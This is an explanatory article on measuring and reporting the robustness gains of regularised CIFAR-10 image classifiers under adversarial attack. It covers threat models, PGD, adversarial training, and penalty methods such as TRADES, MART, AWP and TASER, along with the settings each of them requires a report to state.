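# How to Measure and Report Robustness Gains of Regularised Image Classifiers

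## What does it mean to say that a regulariser made a classifier more robust?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts its parameters to lower a loss, a number that grows with the misfit between the outputs and the correct labels, on a large set of labelled pictures. A regulariser is an extra term in that loss that shapes the classifier in some way beyond fitting the labels, for instance by penalising outputs that change sharply when the picture changes a little. Many papers claim that such a term makes a classifier more robust, meaning harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the picture. This claim always compares two models, one trained with the term and one without, and it depends on how they were attacked.

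### CIFAR-10 and adversarial examples

Most of these claims are based on tests on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, and 118 of them are CIFAR-10 entries. The dataset holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Classifiers are trained on 50,000 of these images and tested on the other 10,000. The test set has 1,000 images per class, so one percentage point of test accuracy is 100 images, and random guessing scores about 10%. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is a list of 3,072 whole numbers.

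An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Ordinary training offers no protection. On RobustBench, as of 2 April 2026, a normally trained network labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0.0% after an attack of the usual strength.

### What the attacker may do

The claim that a regulariser made a classifier "harder to fool" has no definite meaning without a description of the attacker, called a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It calls for one even in papers that aren't about security, because without it either no experiment could contradict the claim or any experiment could.

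In CIFAR-10 work, the attacker's goal is normally to cause any wrong label, though a targeted attacker aims for a specific one. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole model and its parameters. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

Capability is a limit on the size of the change. Write $\delta$ for the list of 3,072 changes to an image. Two measures of its size, or norms, dominate the literature:

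$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance. The radius $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed, as measured by the norm. The *RobustBench* leaderboard paper (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Earlier work had chosen these values so that changes within the radius should not alter the true label.

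Pixel values are usually divided by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, and a radius of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value by up to 8 steps in the original units. A red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and all 3,072 values may move at once. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets the attacker move every value by about 2.3 steps, or a single value by 127. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 is large enough to turn any picture into uniform grey, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that radius.

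### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Its counterpart under attack starts from the worst-case loss. For a classifier with parameters $\theta$, images $x$ with labels $y$, and a loss $L$, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The expression takes the highest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause, then averages it over all images. Counting errors instead of averaging losses gives robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Leaving an image unchanged is also allowed, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

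Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches for a harmful change to each image, and count the images for which it finds none. Finding a harmful change proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, but a failed search may have missed one that exists. Robust accuracy measured with any finite attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

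If a classifier labels 100 images correctly and an attack then fools it on 40 of them, its measured robust accuracy is 60%. A second attack might fool it on only 10 (90% robust accuracy), but if the first attack missed all 10, an attacker who tries both will succeed on 50 images, and robust accuracy falls to 50%. Reporting the worse of the two results (60%) or their average (75%) would overstate robustness. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for attack success to be calculated per image across all attacks. Adding a third attack could lower the 50% but not raise it.

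Published accuracies also fall as the attack gets stronger. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for a small network with a defensive add-on. The same network correctly classifies 57.51% of CIFAR-10 images under a one-step attack, 51.45% under a 20-step attack and 50.05% when the 20-step attack is extended to 100 steps.

Unlike sampling noise, this error does not shrink with more test images. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that average loss on a held-out test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, whereas loss under a particular attack can only underestimate the worst-case loss, and by an unknown amount. In their experiments, the accuracy of PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence from 2017, fell from 75% to below 10% under a stronger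 attack.

Certified methods prove, for a given image, that no change within the radius can alter a correct prediction. The share of images with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it is usually far below the accuracy measured under attack. A five-layer network on RobustBench is a rare exception. Its robust accuracy is 32.24% by proof and 32.64% under attack, so the true value is within a range of 0.4 points. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

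For a claimed gain the upper bound has an awkward consequence. Let $s$ stand for the amount by which an attack overstates a model's robust accuracy. Then

$$\text{measured gain} = \text{true gain} + (s_{\text{regularised}} - s_{\text{baseline}}).$$

The measured gain in robust accuracy can be larger or smaller than the true gain. If a regularised model scores 52% and its baseline 50%, but the attack overstates the regularised model's accuracy by 5 points and the baseline's by 1, the regulariser lowered true robust accuracy by 2 points. The errors cancel only when the attack works equally well on both models, and a regulariser may well change that. For example, it can cause gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them.

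### PGD and adversarial training

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the common tool of the field. From the current image $x^t$ it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, moves every value one small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the allowed range:

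$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls the image back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and the search usually starts from a random point within that radius. The older fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack in the figures above, takes a single step of length $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

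Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own model. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack, and RobustBench now lists the paper's entry at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. The conjecture has been unreliable for models whose gradients are misleading.

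The same paper turned the attack into a training method called adversarial training, which runs PGD against the current network on each batch of training images, then updates the parameters on the perturbed images instead of the originals. It looks for the $\theta$ that minimises the worst-case loss given earlier, using PGD to approximate the maximum. Adversarial training remains the usual baseline. The 2026 paper on activation amplification adds its module to plain adversarial training and to two methods derived from it, TRADES and MART, all using PGD with radius 8/255 and step size 2/255.

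Such a baseline is useful because almost any effect looks large against a normally trained network with 0.0% robust accuracy. Adversarial training has also improved a lot since 2017. The leading RobustBench entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), reaches 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy with a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues still call the problem unsolved.

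### The regularised loss and the claim built on it

Most regularisers fit one template, which Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, write in the form

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, R(f_\theta).$$

The task loss measures the fit to the labels, $R$ is the penalty on the classifier $f_\theta$, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. Penalties fall into two families. An adversarial regulariser runs an attack during training and computes its penalty on the perturbed images. A smoothness regulariser penalises how fast, or how unevenly, the output changes with the input, and often needs no attack; the TASER penalty is an example. The task loss may be ordinary or adversarial, so a smoothness penalty can be added to adversarial training or replace it.

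Saying that a regulariser made a classifier more robust means that the regularised model has higher robust accuracy than the baseline. The gain is the difference between the two in percentage points, and it depends on the attack, the perturbation radius, the training recipe, the regularisation coefficient, the metric and the change in clean accuracy.

The choice of attack alone can determine whether a classifier's measured robustness rises or falls. MeanSparse is an operator added to a trained network, so it isn't a regulariser, but its gain is calculated in the same way. In its RobustBench entry, it is added to the leading model and raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, a gain of 1.57 points. An attack adapted to the operator reduces robust accuracy to 73.10%, which is 0.61 points below the model without it. On another base network, an adapted attack turned a gain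 of 1.01 points into a loss of 2.13.

The training recipe can account for nearly all of an apparent gain. RobustBench lists a 2024 network trained with the new decoupled Kullback-Leibler divergence loss at 67.73% robust accuracy, 23.69 points above the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues. But the newer network was also trained on 20 million synthetic images, and a 2023 entry with the same architecture and the same number of synthetic images reaches 67.31%, which is 0.42 points lower.

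A report should state the exact radius, because several leaderboard entries come from work that used 0.031, about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the penalty, and each positive value yields a different model, so any gain is specific to the regulariser at the strength used. The metric matters too, because two models can rank differently by accuracy at a fixed radius and by the average smallest change that produces an error, a measure Carlini and colleagues describe.

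Clean accuracy is the easiest figure to leave out when comparing a regularised classifier with its baseline. On a test set of 10,000 images, a regulariser that raises accuracy under attack by 2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 8 points gets 200 more images right under attack and 800 fewer right without an attack. Bunzel finds that the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ leaderboard average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, while the best undefended classifier reaches 99.50% clean accuracy, and complains that papers on defences almost never report the undefended figure.

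### Why the reason for wanting robustness matters

The evidence a report needs depends on the reason for studying robustness. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons: to defend against real attackers, to test how a system behaves in the worst case, and to measure how far machines remain from human abilities.

If the aim is security, someone benefits from the error, such as a spammer whose mail gets through a filter. The report then has to describe a plausible attacker and justify the radius as a limit on what that attacker can do. It must also weigh any loss of clean accuracy against the likelihood of an attack. Carlini and colleagues say that any such loss may be too much where attacks are rare and the resulting errors do little harm.

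Worst-case testing is useful even without an adversary, because an attack searches for rare failures that random testing can miss. A system that fails on one in a billion inputs will pass a million random trials more than 99.9% of the time. The report must justify its set of allowed changes, which has to cover whatever the environment could produce by chance. For example, a small ℓ∞ radius covers faint sensor noise but not a tilted camera.

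A comparison with people should use a radius at which they can still name the object easily, and it should report clean and robust accuracy together, because the gap between the two is the finding. Bartoldson and colleagues frame their work this way, contrasting clean accuracy of close to 100% on CIFAR-10 with a best robust accuracy that barely exceeds 70%.

All three aims call for the strongest attack that someone with full knowledge of the defence can devise, but a CIFAR-10 result is better evidence for some aims than for others. Few people would gain anything from making a program misclassify a 32-pixel image, so the security case depends on the method working elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues state that resisting ℓp-bounded changes does not imply resisting realistic attackers, though a model that fails the bounded test will almost certainly fail the realistic one.

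## How do the regularisers work, and which of their settings must be reported?

Readers can learn very little about a regulariser from its coefficient λ alone. λ multiplies a different quantity in each method, and most penalties contain other constants, such as the number of attack steps used to produce the perturbed image. Changing any of these settings changes the trained model and its robustness gain.

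The last layer of a classifier outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the ten logits into probabilities that sum to one. Here $p(x)$ denotes the probabilities at image $x$, $p_y(x)$ the probability of the correct label, and $x'$ a perturbed copy of the image within the radius. The usual task loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x)$, which is small when the correct label gets a high probability.

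### TRADES

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two groups. The first consists of images it gets wrong even without an attack. The second consists of images it gets right but that lie within the radius of a decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Ordinary cross-entropy deals with the first group, and the TRADES penalty deals with the second by pushing the boundary away from the images:

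$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$. It is zero when the two lists of probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

To compute the penalty, the training program copies each image and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. It then runs PGD on the copy to maximise the divergence instead of the loss on the label. The noise is needed because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so an attack that started there would never leave it. The program then updates the parameters to reduce the sum of both terms. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.007 within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031. The penalty does not use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

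Suppose a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.6)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.4)\approx 0.226$. With β = 6, the penalty adds 1.36 to a cross-entropy of 0.105, which is more than nine-tenths of the loss on this image. Swapping the two predictions in the formula gives a divergence of 0.311. Zhang and colleagues allow either order, so a report should state which one it used. Their formula uses the cross-entropy between the two predictions, whereas later papers use the divergence. Cross-entropy equals the divergence plus the entropy of one of the predictions, so minimising it also rewards confident predictions.

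The weight needs the same care because papers write it differently. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ, so a large λ means a weak penalty, while Kozyra and Reinert write it as β and set it to 6. "TRADES with λ = 6" could therefore mean a weight of six or of one sixth.

A report should also give the range of values tried. The CIFAR-10 sweep in the TRADES paper covers weights from 0.1 to 5 on a ResNet-18. At the top of that range, robust accuracy was still rising slowly, while clean accuracy had fallen by almost ten points. The main results use weights of 1 and 6 on a larger network, so 6, the better-known value, lies outside the sweep.

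### MART and adversarial logit pairing

MART, which Wang, Zou and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts from an experiment that the survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes. Its inventors trained a classifier with ten-step PGD until it got 87% of the training images right. They compared the remaining 13% with an equally large sample of correctly classified images. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed during adversarial training reduced the final robustness drastically. Doing the same with the correctly classified sample hardly mattered. MART therefore concentrates its penalty on images that the model finds difficult:

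$$L_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big),$$

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(x'),y\big) = -\log p_y(x') - \log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\big).$$

BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy, which adds a penalty for the most probable wrong class. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ makes MART's second term [large for misclassified images and small for correctly classified ones], as *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) explains. In the two-class example the factor is 0.1, so MART with a coefficient of 5 adds 0.11 to the loss. TRADES with β = 6 adds 1.36 for the same image, about twelve times as much, although the two coefficients are similar.

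Papers use different symbols (λ, β or γ) and different values for MART's coefficient. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) sets it to 6 and credits the original paper for that value, whereas Kozyra and Reinert use 5. Writing "We used MART with the default settings" therefore doesn't give readers enough information to repeat the experiment.

Setting the penalty coefficient to zero also has different effects in TRADES and MART. TRADES reduces to ordinary training because its task loss uses clean images, whereas MART reduces to a form of adversarial training because its task loss uses perturbed images.

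Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) is older than both. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, with $z(x)$ for the logits, it minimises

$$-\alpha\log p_y(x') - (1-\alpha)\log p_y(x) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\|z(x)-z(x')\|_2.$$

The attack finds $x'$ by increasing the loss on the label, as in plain adversarial training, and the penalty then pulls the two sets of logits together. A report has to state both α and λ. Because the penalty acts on logits, halving every logit halves the penalty without changing any predicted label. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) recounts that critics have suspected logit penalties of masking gradients.

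Fakorede and colleagues propose a different term, the root-mean-square gap between the probability of the correct label and the probabilities of the other classes. They multiply this gap by β and subtract it from the loss, but only for perturbed images that the model still classifies correctly. When they add the term to TRADES, they weight the divergence by 1/λ and keep β for the new term. Readers who know β as the TRADES weight will misread the table of settings unless the report prints the whole formula.

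### Adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), often appears in the same tables as the penalties above, but it adds no term to the loss. It perturbs the network's weights as well as the images:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{v}\ L_{\text{adv}}(\theta+v), \qquad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\| \ \text{for every layer } l.$$

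Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on images that an attack has perturbed. The program nudges the weights in the direction that raises this loss, computes the gradient at the nudged weights, then restores the original weights and updates them using that gradient. The method favours weights that can change slightly while the loss stays low. Kozyra and Reinert set γ to 0.005, take one ascent step and begin at epoch 10 (an epoch is one pass through the training images).

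The size of the weight perturbation is critical. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that small perturbations improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, while large ones reduced it significantly. It attributes AWP's gain mainly to the suppression of robust overfitting, the fall in test robust accuracy late in adversarial training. If so, comparing final checkpoints will show a larger gain from AWP than comparing each model's best checkpoint, so a report has to state which checkpoints it compares.

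### Gradient penalties and the first-order bound

The simplest smoothness regulariser penalises the squared length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The Jacobian penalty of Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) works on the model's outputs instead of the loss. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value, which for CIFAR-10 means 10 rows and 3,072 columns. The penalty is its squared Frobenius norm, the sum of all 30,720 squared entries:

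$$R_J = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)\|_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\sum_{k,i}\Big(\frac{\partial z_k(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2.$$

The program computes the derivatives at each image, squares and sums them, and then differentiates the sum with respect to the parameters. Kozyra and Reinert first subtract the mean logit from each logit, and then average over the outputs instead of summing. Averaging alone makes the penalty ten times smaller on CIFAR-10, so the same λ penalises the derivatives a tenth as strongly.

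What does a small gradient guarantee? For a loss $\ell$ with gradient $g$ at $x$, the first-order estimate of the change caused by a perturbation $\delta$ is $g^\top\delta$. Within an ℓ∞ radius the attacker can move every value by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g^\top\delta = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 = \varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|.$$

The bound contains the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, whereas the usual penalty contains the squared ℓ2 norm, so for images, gradients with the same penalty can have very different ℓ1 norms. Suppose the gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 1 and the radius is 8/255. If the gradient is nonzero for only one pixel value, its ℓ1 norm is also 1, which allows a first-order change of 0.03. If it is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, its ℓ1 norm is about 55, which allows a change of 1.74.

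Curvature is a more serious problem, as an example with two inputs shows. Take three functions at the point (0, 0), with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1:

| Function | Squared gradient norm | First-order bound | Largest actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane: $3x_1-2x_2$ | 13 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bent plane: $3x_1-2x_2+20x_1^2$ | 13 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Saddle: $50x_1x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The plane has gradient (3, −2), so the penalty is 9 + 4 = 13 and the bound is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5. An attacker reaches the bound by moving to (0.1, −0.1). The bent plane has the same gradient at the origin and so the same penalty, but its quadratic term adds 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 at (0.1, −0.1). The saddle is flat at the origin, so a gradient penalty evaluated there is zero, yet a move to (0.1, 0.1) raises the function as much as it does for the plane.

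A network can therefore have a low gradient penalty on the training images and still have no robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with an input-gradient penalty from earlier work, and it reached 95.34% clean accuracy but 0% accuracy under a 20-step attack. This result does not show whether the failure came from curvature or from a penalty coefficient that was too small.

### CURE and local linearity regularisation

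Curvature regularisation (CURE), which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced in 2018, penalises a change in the gradient instead of its size:

$$R_{\text{CURE}} = \big\|\nabla\ell(x+hu)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|_2^2, \qquad u=\frac{\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla\ell(x))\|_2}.$$

The program computes the gradient of the loss at the image, takes a step of length $h$ in the direction that a one-step ℓ∞ attack would choose, and computes the gradient again. The penalty is the squared difference between the two gradients, so it is zero if the loss is linear along that step.

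On the bent plane, $u$ is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and the penalty is $800h^2$, so a step of 0.1 gives 8 and a step of 1 gives 800. A value of λ can be interpreted only if the paper also reports $h$ and whether the program divides by $h^2$. The step still matters after dividing, because a real network is not quadratic. A short step measures the bend close to the image, while a long one measures an average over a wider region. CURE also fails to detect the saddle, because the gradient at the origin is zero and gives no direction in which to step.

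Local linearity regularisation (LLR), from Qin, Martens and colleagues in 2019, searches for the worst departure from a straight line anywhere within the radius:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

The full penalty is $\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,|\delta^{*\top}\nabla\ell(x)|$, where $\delta^*$ is the perturbation the search found. The first term reduces curvature and the second reduces slope. Together they correct the first-order bound, because within an ℓ∞ radius $\varepsilon$ the loss can change by at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$. This bound is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 for the bent plane and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 for the saddle, which matches the actual rise in both cases.

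In practice the guarantee is weaker, because implementations approximate $\gamma$ with a few gradient steps. A search that stops early underestimates $\gamma$, just as a weak attack overstates robust accuracy. LLR is a smoothness regulariser by aim, but papers that use it must report the same settings as for an adversarial regulariser: the number of inner steps, their size and the starting point. They must also report two coefficients instead of one.

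### Layerwise spectral penalties

A spectral penalty acts on the weights alone and never looks at an image. For a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_m$ it is

$$R_{\text{spec}}=\sum_{l=1}^{m}\sigma_{\max}(W_l)^2.$$

The largest singular value of a matrix, $\sigma_{\max}$, is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, measured in the ℓ2 norm. If no activation function has a slope steeper than one, the product of the layers' $\sigma_{\max}$ values limits how much a plain stack of layers can magnify any change to the input. Kozyra and Reinert estimate these values by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. Papers should report the number of iterations.

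The limit can be very loose. If one layer doubles the first of two inputs and zeroes the second, and the next layer zeroes the first and doubles the second, the spectral penalty is 4 + 4 = 8 and the product of the factors is 4, but the two layers together output zero for every input. For convolutional layers, the penalty also depends on which matrix is used. Kozyra and Reinert flatten each kernel into a matrix whose largest singular value is generally not that of the convolution itself. Normalisation layers further weaken the link between the penalty and the function the network computes. They rescale their inputs, so shrinking the weights before them lowers the penalty but leaves the function almost the same.

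### TASER

The gradient and Jacobian penalties treat all directions in the input alike. TASER, the 2026 penalty of Kozyra and Reinert, weights directions by the distribution of the training images. Let $\pi(x)$ be the density of that distribution. Its score, $s(x)=\nabla\log\pi(x)$, points in the direction in which images become more typical fastest. For a scalar output $f$ of the classifier, TASER computes

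$$r(x)=\Delta f(x)+s(x)^\top\nabla f(x),$$

where the Laplacian $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input value. This expression is a Stein operator, which means that under suitable conditions it averages to zero over the distribution. The penalty is the variance of $r$ within each batch of images.

The formula is easy to check with Gaussian inputs. For a standard Gaussian the score is $-x$, so the plane from the table gives $r=-3x_1+2x_2$, whose variance, 9 + 4 = 13, equals the plane's gradient penalty. Kozyra and Reinert prove more generally that, with standard Gaussian inputs, TASER equals a gradient penalty plus a penalty on all second derivatives. Real images are thought instead to lie near a thin surface in the space of all pixel values. If so, the score points mostly towards or away from that surface, and the term $s^\top\nabla f$ mostly measures sensitivity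 to changes that move an image off it.

A synthetic experiment supports this reading. Kozyra and Reinert trained a small network on noisy points near a sphere, using TASERLight, a version that drops the Laplacian to reduce computation. The gradient pointing away from the sphere fell from 0.827 to 0.055, while the gradient along it hardly changed (6.117 to 6.217). They trained only one network per configuration and used the exact score, which is unknown for photographs.

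On CIFAR-10 a second model has to estimate the score, and that model becomes part of the regulariser. The adversarial-training runs use a public diffusion model at a fixed noise level, while the runs on corrupted images use a network that Kozyra and Reinert trained themselves. The noise level matters a lot. In a single-seed test on corrupted handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 86.43% to 79.28% when they raised it from 0.03 to 0.10.

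Another setting is hidden in the Laplacian. Adding up 3,072 second derivatives for every image would take too long, so TASER uses Hutchinson's estimator. It draws a vector of random signs $\xi$, computes $\xi^\top H\xi$ from the matrix of second derivatives $H$, and averages over $K$ draws, called probes. The average is correct in expectation, but its square is not. Kozyra and Reinert derive the surplus as

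$$\frac{2}{K}\sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\Big)^2.$$

The saddle shows how large this can be. Its Laplacian is zero everywhere, but every probe returns either +100 or −100. With standard Gaussian inputs, the exact penalty is 10,000. The usual four probes add 2,500, and a single probe would double the penalty. The number of probes therefore changes what the network learns to avoid, as well as how noisy the estimate is.

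The scalar $f$ must also be chosen. For corrupted images, Kozyra and Reinert use the probability of the predicted class. For adversarial training, they use a smooth version of the margin between the correct label's logit and the largest logit among the other labels.

The runs also differ in which image the penalty uses. In the first set, it uses the original training image, while the task loss uses a randomly cropped and flipped copy. In the adversarial runs, it uses the image after any cropping and flipping but before the attack. The phrase "evaluated on clean images" could describe either arrangement. In the adversarial runs with full augmentation, TASER lowered robust accuracy. Kozyra and Reinert suspect that the score model does not fit the altered images, though their test does not isolate the cause.

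The training time a penalty adds depends on the training method it is combined with. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, one epoch took 156 seconds with full TASER, 42 with TASERLight and 41 with the Jacobian penalty, not counting the time to prepare the score model. In the separate ResNet-18 experiments, TASER multiplied training time by 2.45 for ordinary training but by only 1.17 to 1.27 for the adversarial methods, presumably because the attack steps already take up most of their training time.

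### Why a coefficient does not transfer

The penalties above measure different things in different units. TRADES compares probabilities, the Jacobian penalty squares a slope, and TASER squares a quantity built from second derivatives. Some of them also depend on the pixel scale. Storing pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1 doubles their range and halves every slope. For an otherwise identical classifier, the TRADES divergence stays the same, but the Jacobian penalty falls to a quarter and the TASER penalty to a sixteenth, so keeping λ fixed would weaken TASER sixteenfold.

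For their runs on corrupted data, Kozyra and Reinert therefore calibrate λ separately for each penalty:

$$\lambda=\rho\,\frac{G_{\text{task}}}{G_R}.$$

$G_{\text{task}}$ and $G_R$ are the root-mean-square norms of the gradients of the task loss and of the penalty with respect to the parameters, measured on eight fixed batches before training begins. The ratio ρ is the initial size of the penalty's gradient, after multiplying by λ, relative to the task gradient. If the task gradient has norm 2 and the penalty's gradient has norm 400, then ρ = 0.01 gives λ = 0.00005. With the same ρ, a penalty whose gradient has norm 0.1 would get λ = 0.2. These coefficients differ by a factor of 4,000, but the weighted penalty gradients have the same initial norm.

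The search then covers ρ instead of λ. On most datasets, Kozyra and Reinert tried 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. On CIFAR-10 they tried 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, except for full TASER, where they tried only 0.001 and 0.01 because it needs more compute. They chose among these by accuracy on clean validation images and then kept the coefficient fixed. The calibration equalises the methods only at the first step, since both gradients change during training. The adversarial-training runs, which supply the paper's results on robust accuracy under attack, skip the calibration and use λ = 1 by default.

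Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, base their first λ on the value of the penalty instead of its gradient. They take the cross-entropy of a random guess in bits, which is $\log_2$ of the number of classes (about 3.3 for ten classes), and divide it by the penalty measured on a normally trained model. They then search upwards and downwards, training for one epoch at each value. If the training cross-entropy reaches the level of random guessing, λ is too high. The procedure aims for the largest λ that doesn't reduce validation accuracy, which need not be the one that makes the model most robust.

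Fidel and colleagues' penalty compares the activity of individual neurons on an image and on five randomly perturbed copies of it, which adds two more settings, the number of copies and their distance from the image. They apply the penalty to an already trained network at a low learning rate, whereas Kozyra and Reinert train from scratch with the penalty applied throughout. A coefficient tuned for one of these schedules has no obvious meaning for the other.

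### The activation function

Each neuron passes its input through an activation function, which papers on regularisers do not always name. The most common one, ReLU, returns the larger of its input and zero. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink, so a network of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear. The exact Laplacian of any of its logits is therefore zero at almost every image, and penalising it would do nothing. Some curvature remains if the penalty acts on a softmax probability or a smooth margin, because those functions are curved. CURE's finite difference can also detect curvature, because a step of length $h$ may cross several kinks. Kozyra and Reinert use the smooth activation SiLU in their runs on corrupted data. They name no activation for the ResNet-18 in their adversarial runs, but the standard ResNet-18 uses ReLU.

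The activation also changes robust accuracy directly, with no regulariser involved. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same adversarial-training method and different activations, then ran AutoAttack at 8/255. Some of their results:

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
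|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite (kink) | 85.23 | 51.37 |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88 | 51.69 |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53 | 48.08 |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39 | 43.11 |
| Tuned Swish | 7.0 | 87.24 | 54.79 |

Swish is the function $x/(1+e^{-\alpha x})$ with α = 1, and its largest second derivative is α/2. In the last row, raising α to 14 (the tuned version) added 6.7 points of robust accuracy, more than many papers report for a new regulariser. If a regularised model uses a smooth activation because its penalty needs second derivatives, and the baseline uses ReLU, the gain combines the effects of the penalty and the activation.

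Yu and colleagues find the best robustness when the largest second derivative lies between 4 and 10, and they see the same pattern with two network sizes, three training methods and CIFAR-100. They trained only one network per setting. The tuned version is the best of a wide sweep, but the standard functions had no such tuning, so the result in the last row is probably slightly inflated. The second derivative cannot fully explain the differences in robustness, because ELU has a larger one than GELU or Swish and is much less robust than either.

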